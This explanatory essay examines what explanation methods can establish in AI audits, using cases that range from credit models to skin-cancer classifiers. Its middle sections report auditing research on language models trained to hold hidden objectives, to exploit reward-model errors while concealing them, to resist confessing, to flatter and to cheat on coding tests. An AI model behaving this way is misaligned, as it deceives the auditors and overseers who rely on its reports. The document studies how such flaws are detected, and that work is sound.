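# What explanation methods cannot check in an AI audit: security, the origin of training data, and behaviour in use

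## Audits, criteria and explanation methods

In an AI audit, an auditor checks an AI system against stated requirements and must be able to show why it meets or fails each one. An explanation method is any technique that describes how a trained model gets from an input to an output. Auditors are interested in these methods because a modern neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read those numbers and tell why the network refused a loan or flagged a scan.

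Some audit requirements concern the computation that an explanation describes. Others concern whether a company had the right to use its training data, who can log in to the server that holds the model, or what staff do with the model's advice after launch. Even a flawless explanation of the computation could leave these questions unanswered, so an auditor needs a way to tell, before the work starts, which requirements an explanation can settle.

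### What an auditor does

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains the usual vocabulary for audits. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers evidence and compares it with a set of criteria. The criteria are requirements, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. Evidence is any record, statement of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. The comparison produces findings of conformity or nonconformity. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage matters such as quality or information security, but it allows other uses if the auditors are competent to carry them out.

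Suppose a rule forbids a lender from using nationality in credit decisions. The rule is the criterion. Evidence might include the list of data fields the credit model receives and the model's scores for pairs of applications that differ only in nationality. The finding is whether the lender complies.

For ISO, independence means that auditors stand apart from the activity they audit wherever practicable and base their findings only on the evidence. That evidence is nearly always a sample, because an audit has a deadline and a budget, so confidence in the conclusion depends on how well the auditor sampled. The purpose of ISO's principles is that auditors who work separately should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. This is a useful standard for explanations too. If two competent auditors can fairly reach opposite verdicts from the same explanation, it has not settled whether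 the criterion is met.

Audits also differ by who carries them out. A company may audit itself, a customer may audit a supplier, or an outside body such as a certifier or public authority may audit the company. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders do not regard internal AI audits as credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

The same chapter distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Transparency is the availability of information about a system. Explainability is the degree to which people can see and understand its processes and decisions. Auditability is the capacity of a system, including the organisation's processes for building and running it, to be independently evaluated against standards. Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be auditable even if nobody can explain the model. Their example is an audit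 of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias after comparing the tool's scores with what later happened to the defendants, without needing an explanation of the formula. Verma and colleagues still count opacity among the serious technical barriers to auditing, so on their account explainability helps an audit but is not required for one.

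### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends first on the access the developer grants. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input), and can partly retrain the model to see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's internal test results.

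Casper and colleagues use the term "grey-box access" for levels of access between black-box and white-box. At the level closest to white-box, an auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights, which addresses much of a developer's concern about theft.

Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access do not form a simple ladder in which each level includes everything below it and adds more. In Casper and colleagues' table of the techniques each kind of access permits, white-box access allows mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal representations and computations as causes of its behaviour, but not an evaluation of the training data. An auditor can therefore have all of a model's weights without being able to see the data it learned from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access slightly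 more broadly, to include source code and the training procedure, but still typically excludes the training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box access as a minimum, because querying the actual system produces concrete evidence about it, which a document describing it does not. Casper and colleagues object that queries alone do not reveal a system's parts. A commercial chatbot, for example, may combine a language model with separate filters for incoming and outgoing text, and an auditor who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. The distinction between a model and the system around it also matters for explanations, because most explanation methods apply to the model alone.

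### What goes into an explanation and what comes out

The main families of explanation method differ in what they need and what they produce. A bank's credit model, which scores applicants on their income, debts and employment history, can illustrate several of them.

Feature attribution takes a model, one input and usually a reference input, such as the average applicant, and calculates how much each part of the input pushed the output up or down. For a simple weighted sum, the contribution of feature $i$ is exactly $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. These contributions add up to the difference between the two scores. The output of a neural network cannot be divided this simply, so attribution methods approximate the contributions, for instance by measuring how the output responds to small changes in each feature. For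 an image, the result is a heat map over the pixels, known as a saliency map.

A counterfactual explanation is an input similar to the original one for which the model would have produced a preferred outcome. For example, a model that rejected a loan applicant with debts of 12,000 euros would have approved the loan if the debts had been 9,000 euros. Producing the explanation requires the model, the original input and the preferred outcome. An auditor with black-box access can search for counterfactuals, given enough queries.

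Local surrogate models also need only queries. The analyst creates many slight variations on one application, records the model's score for each, and fits a small readable model, perhaps a formula with four terms, to those scores. The small model approximates the large one for cases close to that application. Researchers call any explanation of a single decision a local explanation, and they call an attempt to approximate the whole model with a readable one a global explanation.

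Probes require white-box access. The analyst runs inputs that people have labelled through the network, collects its internal activations, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. If a probe can recover an applicant's sex from activations in the middle of a credit model that never received sex as an input, the information is present there in some form, but this does not establish whether the model uses it.

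Sparse autoencoders take a large collection of unlabelled activations and break each one down into a few components from a long learned dictionary. An activation vector $h$ becomes approximately $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions and nearly all the coefficients $f_i$ are zero. Researchers then label each component according to the inputs that switch it on. In work on circuits, researchers look for the connected set of components that carries out a particular task. They check this set by switching parts off or altering them and watching whether the behaviour changes.

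Finally, a language model can produce an explanation as text, either as a chain of reasoning before its answer or as a justification afterwards. This requires only a prompt. The text is itself an output of the model and may not match the computation that produced the answer. How well an explanation matches that computation is called its faithfulness, which is a concern for every family of methods here.

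All these methods use a model, some data to run through it, and sometimes labels or a preferred outcome. None of them uses contracts, server access logs or records of what happened to the borrowers.

### One column among seven

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the TÜV association of technical inspection companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) held a workshop on auditing AI in October 2021. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) turned the workshop's results into a Certification Readiness Matrix, which sets out what auditors might have to check. The columns are seven aspects of an AI system: security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability and explainability, traceability, and risk management. The rows are the phases of the system's life, together with its embedding in an organisation, a use and the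 physical world. Each cell holds a score for how fully an auditor can check that aspect at that phase, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully).

The scores deserve little weight. Berghoff and colleagues describe them as rough estimates from experience and intuition, because they had not yet worked out detailed scoring rules. They scored the applications presented in ten talks and kept the highest value in each cell, so the matrix shows the best that anyone at the workshop could do rather than ordinary practice. Its seven columns are also incomplete, because they leave out bias, data privacy and human oversight, which the paper acknowledges are important but treats as out of scope.

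The list of aspects is more useful than the numbers. Interpretability and explainability share one of the seven columns, so an auditor who could give that column full marks in every row would still have six to fill. Berghoff and colleagues define them as the ability of humans to understand the system's decision process. Traceability and risk management, and in part performance, were the most auditable, because auditors could largely adapt methods they already had for conventional products. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability were the furthest behind. So in 2022 the workshop's organisers regarded explanation as one of the immature audit methods, while some of the criteria that auditors could already handle well depended mostly on documents and logs.

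In one of the talks, a team from Vienna and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a lane-keeping system for cars in which a very small network, modelled on the nervous system of a threadworm, controls the steering. The network is simple enough for people to follow its operation in detail. Its inputs, however, are 32 values that a larger, conventional image-processing network extracts from the camera picture. Even a complete explanation of both networks would cover only how the car steers from a given picture, not who may install new software in the car or whether the manufacturer keeps a record of the versions on the road.

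BSI also writes its own audit criteria. According to *A5* (2026), a notice from the German security consultancy usd, BSI published a draft of A5, an audit framework for trustworthy AI, in July 2026 and took comments until the end of August. The framework's first module contains criteria that apply regardless of technology or use.

### The case for auditing with explanations

Martin Krutský's group at the Czech Technical University in Prague has made a good argument, in several short papers, that a list of criteria, however long, is the wrong place to start. *Dimensions of Explainability in AI Alignment* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) begins with the failure of two alternatives. Rules written from the top down are too ambiguous for the situations that AI systems encounter, and models trained on a measure of good behaviour learn to score well on it without doing what their designers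 wanted. Because these systems operate in complex and changing surroundings, some failures will be unforeseen, and nobody can write a test for a failure they have not thought of. People therefore have to keep watching, and they need to see how the model works to do so usefully.

Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025), in *RAI at KU Leuven*, apply this to auditing. They argue that safety criteria cannot be fully specified in technical terms, so auditors should have explanation methods that let them react as new concerns arise. They also make a political argument. A few companies develop the largest models, and explanations would give outsiders some means of challenging them.

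The group's May 2025 paper has five dimensions for judging an explanation method: whether lay people can understand it, whether auditors can, whether it represents the model accurately, whether anyone can act on it, and whether it still works on very large models. These criteria conflict. An explanation simple enough for a loan applicant may lack the detail an auditor needs, and a more accurate explanation often takes more computing power. A later paper by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, rearranges the list into six desiderata: faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, intuitiveness, verifiability against expert knowledge, actionability and scalability. It treats faithfulness as important for every audience. For an auditor checking compliance it adds verifiability and scalability, and for a person affected by a decision it adds intuitiveness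 and actionability, so that the person can see how to get a different result.

Casper and colleagues give a reason to think the group is right about a large class of cases. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reach its decisions through biased reasoning, and a developer who has seen the tests can adjust the outputs on the tested cases without fixing the flaw. An auditor who could see the reasoning might catch this flaw, which a fixed set of tests would miss.

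Krutský and colleagues describe the auditor's task by assuming a regulation under which the model should behave in a certain way, with explanations as the means of checking. That assumption is sensible for their purpose, but it limits the argument to requirements about the model's behaviour. Unforeseen requirements may also concern how companies acquire data, or what happens to a model after a supplier changes the software around it. Excellent explanation tools let an auditor ask new questions about the computation at short notice, but they do not help the auditor check these other requirements.

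### The identifiability test

A simple test separates the two situations. Take a criterion, and imagine two systems, one of which meets it while the other does not. If both could yield the same explanations, then an auditor who has only the explanations cannot decide the criterion. Statisticians use the word identifiable for a quantity that the available evidence is able to pin down, and the idea carries over. Write $C(s)$ for the true verdict on system $s$, and $E(s)$ for all the evidence the auditor collects about it. The criterion is identifiable from that evidence if, for any two systems the auditor might be facing,

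$$E(s_1) = E(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; C(s_1) = C(s_2).$$

A single pair of systems with the same evidence and different verdicts is enough to break the condition.

An audit criterion might require a lender to have permission to use every record in its training data. One lender, Alder, pays a credit bureau for a licence to a file of past loans and trains a credit model on it. Another lender, Birch, gets a copy of the same file from a bureau employee who had no right to share it. Birch runs the same training program with the same settings, random starting point and hardware, and ends up with a model whose weights are identical to those of Alder's model. Alder meets the criterion and Birch does not.

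An auditor with full white-box access gets the same explanations for both models. Feature attribution assigns each applicant's features the same contributions at both lenders. The counterfactuals match, and so do the local surrogates if the auditor uses the same input variations. A probe trained on Alder's activations performs identically on Birch's, and a sparse autoencoder yields the same dictionary for both. Better explanation methods, or any other analysis of the weights, would not help because there is no difference between the models to detect.

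One might hope that the explanations would at least shift the odds. They do not. By Bayes' rule, an auditor should multiply the prior odds that a lender had permission by the ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{permission})}{P(E \mid \text{no permission})}.$$

This ratio is exactly 1 between Alder and Birch, so the analysis leaves the auditor as uncertain as before. The licence agreement and the bureau's delivery records, which are outside-the-box evidence, would distinguish the two. Identifiability always depends on the available evidence, so with these documents, assuming they are genuine, the auditor can decide a criterion that they could not decide before.

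The example works because an unlicensed copy of a file has the same contents as a licensed one. It does not depend on the two models having identical weights, which rarely happens in practice. If Birch had used a different random starting point, its weights would differ from Alder's, and so would some of the explanations. But those differences would come from the starting point, so the auditor could not use them to tell whether a company had permission to use the data.

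Explanation methods pass the test for some criteria. Suppose a credit score must not depend on the applicant's postcode. A model that meets this criterion computes differently from one that does not, and a faithful, sufficiently detailed explanation will differ between them. The auditor can therefore look for the answer in the model's computation, although a real method may still lead to a wrong verdict if it is unfaithful or misses the relevant part of the network.

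### What a criterion is about

Pairs like Alder and Birch are easy to construct for whole classes of criteria, so it seems useful to sort criteria by the facts that determine whether they are met. Some criteria, such as the rule on postcodes, are about the model's computation. Others are about its training history: where the data came from, who changed it, and which model the training produced.

Other criteria concern the system around the model, including servers, filters, user accounts and the organisation in charge. Two banks can run the same model and still differ on these criteria, for example if one has left an administrator's password unchanged since installation. BSI already divides audits of cloud services roughly this way. According to its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, a customer needs one audit report on conventional IT security and management and another on AI-specific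 risks, and only the two together give a full assessment of information security.

The remaining criteria are about use over time. Two lenders may launch the same model on the same day. The local economy may then change for one of them, so that the scores stop predicting who repays. Or the loan officers at one lender may check the model's recommendations while those at the other approve whatever appears on the screen. In either case, explanations of the model on launch day would be the same for both lenders.

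The seven columns of the German matrix sort as follows, though several of them straddle more than one kind.

| Criterion in the matrix | What it covers | Facts that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including manipulated inputs, poisoned training data and theft of information | Computation, training history and surrounding system |
| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and assets from harm | Computation, surrounding system and use over time |
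| Performance | Results on the relevant measures | Computation, checked against real outcomes, and use over time |
| Robustness | Stable operation under natural variation, including situations absent from training | Computation, and the range of situations in use |
| Interpretability and explainability | Whether people can understand the decision process | Computation |
| Traceability | Records of design decisions, data, models, training and operation | Training history, surrounding system and use over time |
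| Risk management | How the organisation identifies, ranks and reduces risks | Surrounding system and use over time |

Only interpretability depends entirely on the model's computation. Security, safety, performance and robustness depend partly on it, so explanations can contribute evidence there, but an auditor has to divide these criteria into narrower questions before using that evidence. Asking whether a credit model is secure, for example, combines several questions. Whether a small change to an application can flip the decision is a question about the computation. Whether somebody slipped false records into the training file is a question about history, even if the records left a trace in the model, and whether an outsider can download the weights depends on the server.

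## What explanation methods have found in audited models

A skin-cancer classifier may base its diagnosis on the mole or on a ruler that a doctor laid beside it. A good explanation should help show which one it uses, because that is a fact about the classifier's computation. Researchers have used explanation methods to find image classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues.

An auditor can use explanations to confirm a suspected flaw, to find a flaw that nobody suspected, or to show that a model has no flaw of a certain kind. The first task is the easiest. The auditor needs one good experiment to confirm that rulers in an image influence a diagnosis. Finding an unsuspected influence is much harder because the auditor has to search without knowing what to look for. Showing that no irrelevant object influences any diagnosis is the hardest, because the auditor would have to rule out every such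 object in every image the model might receive.

### Rulers, plasters and red skin

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, label the parts of an image classifier automatically. For each neuron, a single unit of the network, they collect the images that activate it most strongly and crop each one to the region that an attribution method marks as relevant. They pass the crops to a second network of the CLIP type, which developers train to place pictures and written descriptions in a common space, so that a photograph of a ruler lands near the word "ruler". The average position of the crops, $\vartheta_k$, represents what neuron $k$ responds to. To look for ruler neurons, the analyst converts the word into a vector $\vartheta_{\text{ruler}}$ and calculates

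$$s(\vartheta_{\text{ruler}}, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k)$$

for every neuron, where $s$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is the vector for an empty description. Separate relevance scores estimate how much each neuron contributed to a particular decision.

The group applied the method to a network trained to tell melanoma from other skin conditions. Dermatologists use a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, a ragged border and unusual colours, and the group turned it into a list of concepts that should matter. A second list held spurious cues reported in earlier studies, including rulers, plasters, hairs and reddened skin. These features accompany a diagnosis in the training images but are not medically relevant. The search found neurons for a measuring scale, a blue plaster and red skin. According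 to the relevance scores, red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while the scale counted slightly more towards melanoma.

Dreyer and colleagues then tried two corrections. In the first, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer. In the second, they removed the training images with artefacts and retrained the network with artefacts pasted at random onto the remaining images, so that a ruler or plaster no longer predicted anything. Both corrections raised accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it went from 71.4 to 72.8 percent.

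The group also tested both corrections on clean images into which they had pasted rulers or plasters, or in which they had tinted the skin red. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to these artefacts. In the network with 40 neurons removed, a red tint still cut accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20 percent. This is odd because the relevance scores had linked red skin to "not melanoma", so a tint should have made those images easier to classify. The explanation had identified a cue that affects the model but had not fully described its effect. An auditor who accepted the removal of the labelled neurons as a repair would have approved a faulty classifier. Finding the fault required an experiment on the model's outputs.

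These findings all confirmed known suspicions, but the same paper has an example closer to discovery, in a network that sorts everyday photographs into a thousand classes. Some of the neurons that contributed to the class "ox" matched nothing on the researchers' list of concepts. The images that activated these neurons showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. The researchers then tested the network on generated pictures that contained an Indian person, a cart and palm trees but no ox. It ranked "ox" among its five most likely classes for more than half of them. The network also used some spurious or background feature for each of the 26 other classes they examined, such as snow for "shovel".

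Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the older explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not know which spurious cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Separating out the neurons that match no expected concept gives the auditor somewhere to start, but a person still has to recognise what the images have in common. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things at once, so their images may have no common theme.

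### The model with a hidden objective

Researchers often use an auditing game to test whether an audit can uncover an unsuspected flaw in a language model. They plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who do not know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a game in 2025, and later studies have reused their model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the developers trained the audited model in two stages. They first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which claimed to have discovered 52 preferences shared by all reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed preference was for recipes that include chocolate, and another was against advising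 people to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds only by reporting the common cause of these behaviours, which is that the model exploits what it learned about errors in reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the hidden objective. This was a success for auditing, but it depended heavily on evidence from outside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at the task relied crucially on access to the training data.

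In a follow-up experiment, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could solve the game with the help of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the documents about the Oxford study. So a tool that appears to read the model's internals may partly work as a search engine for the model's training documents. An auditor with white-box access but no access to the training data would not have had the working version of the tool.

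Ordinary text search was also effective. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a tool that searched only the first-stage documents, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to be in the second stage and mostly searched there.

### Putting activations into words

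Fraser-Taliente's group wanted to remove the dependence on training data. Their natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The second receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

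where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. If the second model can recover the activation from the text, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers got readable text by first training both models on ordinary summaries, but the explanations still include made-up details. One explanation mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", although the prompt contained nothing like it. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check important findings with other methods.

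Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the autoencoder won the auditing game 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to training data. Agents without it won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder's training text did not include the documents about the Oxford study, so the information came from the model itself and not from copied documents.

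The agents had an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where previous work on the same model had located a component for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often revealed individual preferences but not the idea that connects them. Even with the earlier layer, more than four in five audits failed to find the common cause.

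Outside the game, the tool has helped with a flaw that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations referred to Russian long before anything in the message suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a message translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They confirmed this by searching the training data and finding such examples.

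### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on a single model is a weak test, because the tool may happen to suit that model's flaw. AuditBench has 56 models, all built on the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour, and then used two methods of training the model not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

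The agent could always chat with the model, and with chat alone it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best results came from black-box tools that used a second language model to write many varied prompts. The most successful tool had the audited model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which raised the rate to 58.0 percent. A similar tool that had the model write the user's next message reached 53.2 percent. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

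White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make its answers more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. The altered models' answers often included false confessions of misconduct, which misled the agent.

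One behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In one model, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active components included several for AI governance and regulation. The agent learned from these what to ask about. But two of the black-box tools led to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs by making the model write users' messages. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different companies.

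A tool can also give the right clue without helping the audit. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found components for programming problems, but the investigating agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. White-box tools may therefore have done poorly partly because of the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with the tools, and the agent here, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when new.

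The scoring is generous in that each run ends with ten guesses and the agent succeeds if any of them is right. A regulator could not act on a report that makes ten accusations, nine of them false, so the agent would still have to test each guess on the model, which is again black-box work.

*Pando* (2026), another benchmark of models with planted behaviours, warns that comparisons like these can mislead, because a white-box tool may seem to add information when it has only prompted the model more effectively. It therefore gives white-box and black-box methods the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. It also varies whether the model explains itself truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method. Auditors most need internal evidence when they have reason to doubt what the model reports about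 itself, so a benchmark containing only models that explain themselves truthfully will undervalue that evidence.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes depend on labelled examples, so they can only help investigate something that somebody already suspects. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and could in principle contain a component for something nobody thought of.

When auditors already suspect a particular problem, simpler tools tend to work better. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that plain linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes built on the components of sparse autoencoders, particularly for kinds of request absent from the probes' training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. The plain probes' advantage makes sense because an autoencoder uses its capacity to reproduce the whole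 activation and may lose the direction the auditor needs, whereas a plain probe is fitted only to that direction.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding too much from a probe's success. A related technique, TCAV, can measure whether the network uses the concept that a probe has detected. But Dreyer and colleagues point out that neither method examines the rest of the network, which may rely on other spurious cues.

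Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results in finding unsuspected flaws. They gave the AuditBench agent little benefit overall, and they did not reliably help when the hidden-objective game was repeated without training data. They may do better when the auditor has other models for comparison. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) builds a shared dictionary of components from a panel of reference models, then looks for anything in the audited model that the dictionary does not cover. In its tests on planted objectives, the objective ranked first on average in the method's output, compared with twelfth for a sparse autoencoder trained on the audited model alone and ninth for one trained jointly on the audited model and a single reference model. The approach depends on suitable reference models. If they share the flaw, the dictionary will cover it and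 the method will miss it.

*Value Probes* (2026) proposes a more modest use for probes. Automated auditing programs hold many conversations with a model and choose which to pursue by reading the text. A probe on the model's activations could predict which conversations are likely to lead to bad behaviour, so the program can focus on those. The evidence for a finding would still be the conversation, which anyone can read and repeat, and a wrong prediction would only waste time.

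### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Brief training on a single behaviour tends to leave a trace in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated to that behaviour, so an investigator can look for content that is out of place. *How to train your model organism* (2026) repeats tests that can exploit this trace further, in some cases by giving the tool the difference between the altered model's activations and the original model's. An auditor can do the same only if the developer provides an earlier version of the model, and the comparison may still miss a natural flaw because both versions may have it.

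In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanation tools on behaviour that arose by itself. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI agent then picked out unexpected answers and edited the prompts to look for the cause. In one example, a function had parameters named "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 attempts the model misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. The names had evidently misled the model, because the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

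The researchers then turned such experiments into a test. An AI agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes when the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no when it had changed it by at most 15. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions across two audited models and predicting agents from three companies. Karvonen helped to invent activation oracles and his three co-authors worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so they had little reason to hope for this result.

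The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined that tool's published successes, including the model that answered in Russian, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

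The test includes only behaviour whose cause shows up when someone edits the prompt. An auditor can run that experiment directly, without a tool to predict the result, and a full investigation costs one or two dollars. The tools could still be useful where no clean experiment exists, such as when judging whether a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The researchers also barred the tools from altering activations, because that would come close to running the experiment itself. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations, but not against every white-box method.

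### Why excluding a flaw is harder

An auditor who finds or confirms a flaw can demonstrate it, for example by showing that the model misdiagnoses a tinted skin image. Nobody then has to trust the explanation that suggested the test. An auditor who reports that a flaw is absent can only point to a search that didn't find it, and the value of that result depends on how likely the search was to find the flaw if it existed.

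Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has a hidden objective and that it has none. The auditor runs a search that detects such objectives with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has one anyway is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-d)}{0.5\,(1-d)+0.5}=\frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

If a search with the 15 percent success rate from the hidden-objective game finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 50 to 46 percent. The best tool on the easiest AuditBench models succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs, which would lower the probability to 12 percent. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, which would lower it to 44 percent. An auditor of a new model does not know which of these rates applies. Repeating the search helps less than running independent searches would, because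 runs with the same tool tend to miss the same behaviours.

These figures make the search look better than it is, because real auditors raise false alarms. AuditBench does not measure how often, since every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent has to submit guesses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) lets its AI auditor answer that a model has no hidden behaviour. But it also tells the auditor to commit to the most likely behaviour even when the evidence is weak, and warns that many planted behaviours cannot appear in answers to the auditing questions. Those instructions are reasonable for a contest in finding flaws, but an auditor who has to certify that a model has none would need to avoid naming a behaviour on weak evidence.

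With a complete account of a model's computation, an auditor could rule out a flaw without searching for examples. This is possible for very simple models. If a credit score is a weighted sum and the weight on the applicant's age is zero, age has no direct effect on any score. Every current account of a large network leaves something out. The natural-language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations they described, which came from a single layer. The remainder might be noise, or it might contain the flaw. A backdoor, which is behaviour planted to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, is especially hard to rule out because the relevant activity may not occur on any input the auditor tries.

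Auditors can still rule out narrower possibilities. They can report that pasting a ruler into 2,000 test images changed no diagnosis, or that a probe for a given concept performed no better than chance at a given layer. The reporting template in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* requires auditors to state which reference models, test texts and part of the network each finding covers, and which doubts remain.

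## When the auditor cannot take the explanation on trust

In the audits described so far, the investigators ran their tools on the model themselves. A borrower whose application a bank has rejected can only read the explanation the bank sends, because the bank holds the model and runs the explanation method. An auditor who acts for many borrowers may see only a collection of these explanations.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the bank also benefits if its letters give a reason nobody can contest, because the true reason might help the applicant prove discrimination in court. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a provider can make common explanation methods misrepresent a model. The auditor therefore has to treat the explanation as a claim by an interested party. Several theoretical papers have worked out how far anyone can check such a claim.

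### One answer from a remote service

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service with a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but gives them some other reason. They divide the inputs of a classifier $C$ into permitted features $x_l$ and forbidden features $x_d$. The classifier is legitimate if changing the forbidden features never changes a decision:

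$$C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d') \quad \text{for all } x_l, x_d, x_d'.$$

Suppose a bank writes to a loan applicant that it rejects anyone with debts above 10,000 euros. She can confirm that her debts are 12,000 euros and that the bank rejected her, but not that it rejects everyone else with debts above the limit. Without that general claim, the letter gives her no information about how the bank decides.

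Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no procedure can tell from one decision and one explanation whether a classifier is legitimate, meaning that it ignores the forbidden features. For any applicant and any decision, some legitimate classifier reaches that decision. Where only two decisions are possible, exactly half of all legitimate classifiers do. An honest bank could therefore have sent the applicant the same decision and explanation.

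Comparing several answers can reveal more. If two applicants have the same permitted features and receive different decisions, the forbidden features must have made the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair:

$$x_l^1 = x_l^2 \quad\text{and}\quad C(x^1) \neq C(x^2).$$

One incoherent pair proves that the classifier is not legitimate, and every illegitimate classifier has at least one such pair. The test uses only the decisions, so once the auditor knows which features the bank may use, the explanations add nothing to the test.

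Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard such pairs are to find by training 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They treated employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden features, and swapped their values between 50 test customers. Swapping all four features changed the decision in 4.25 percent of cases, while swapping only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27 percent.

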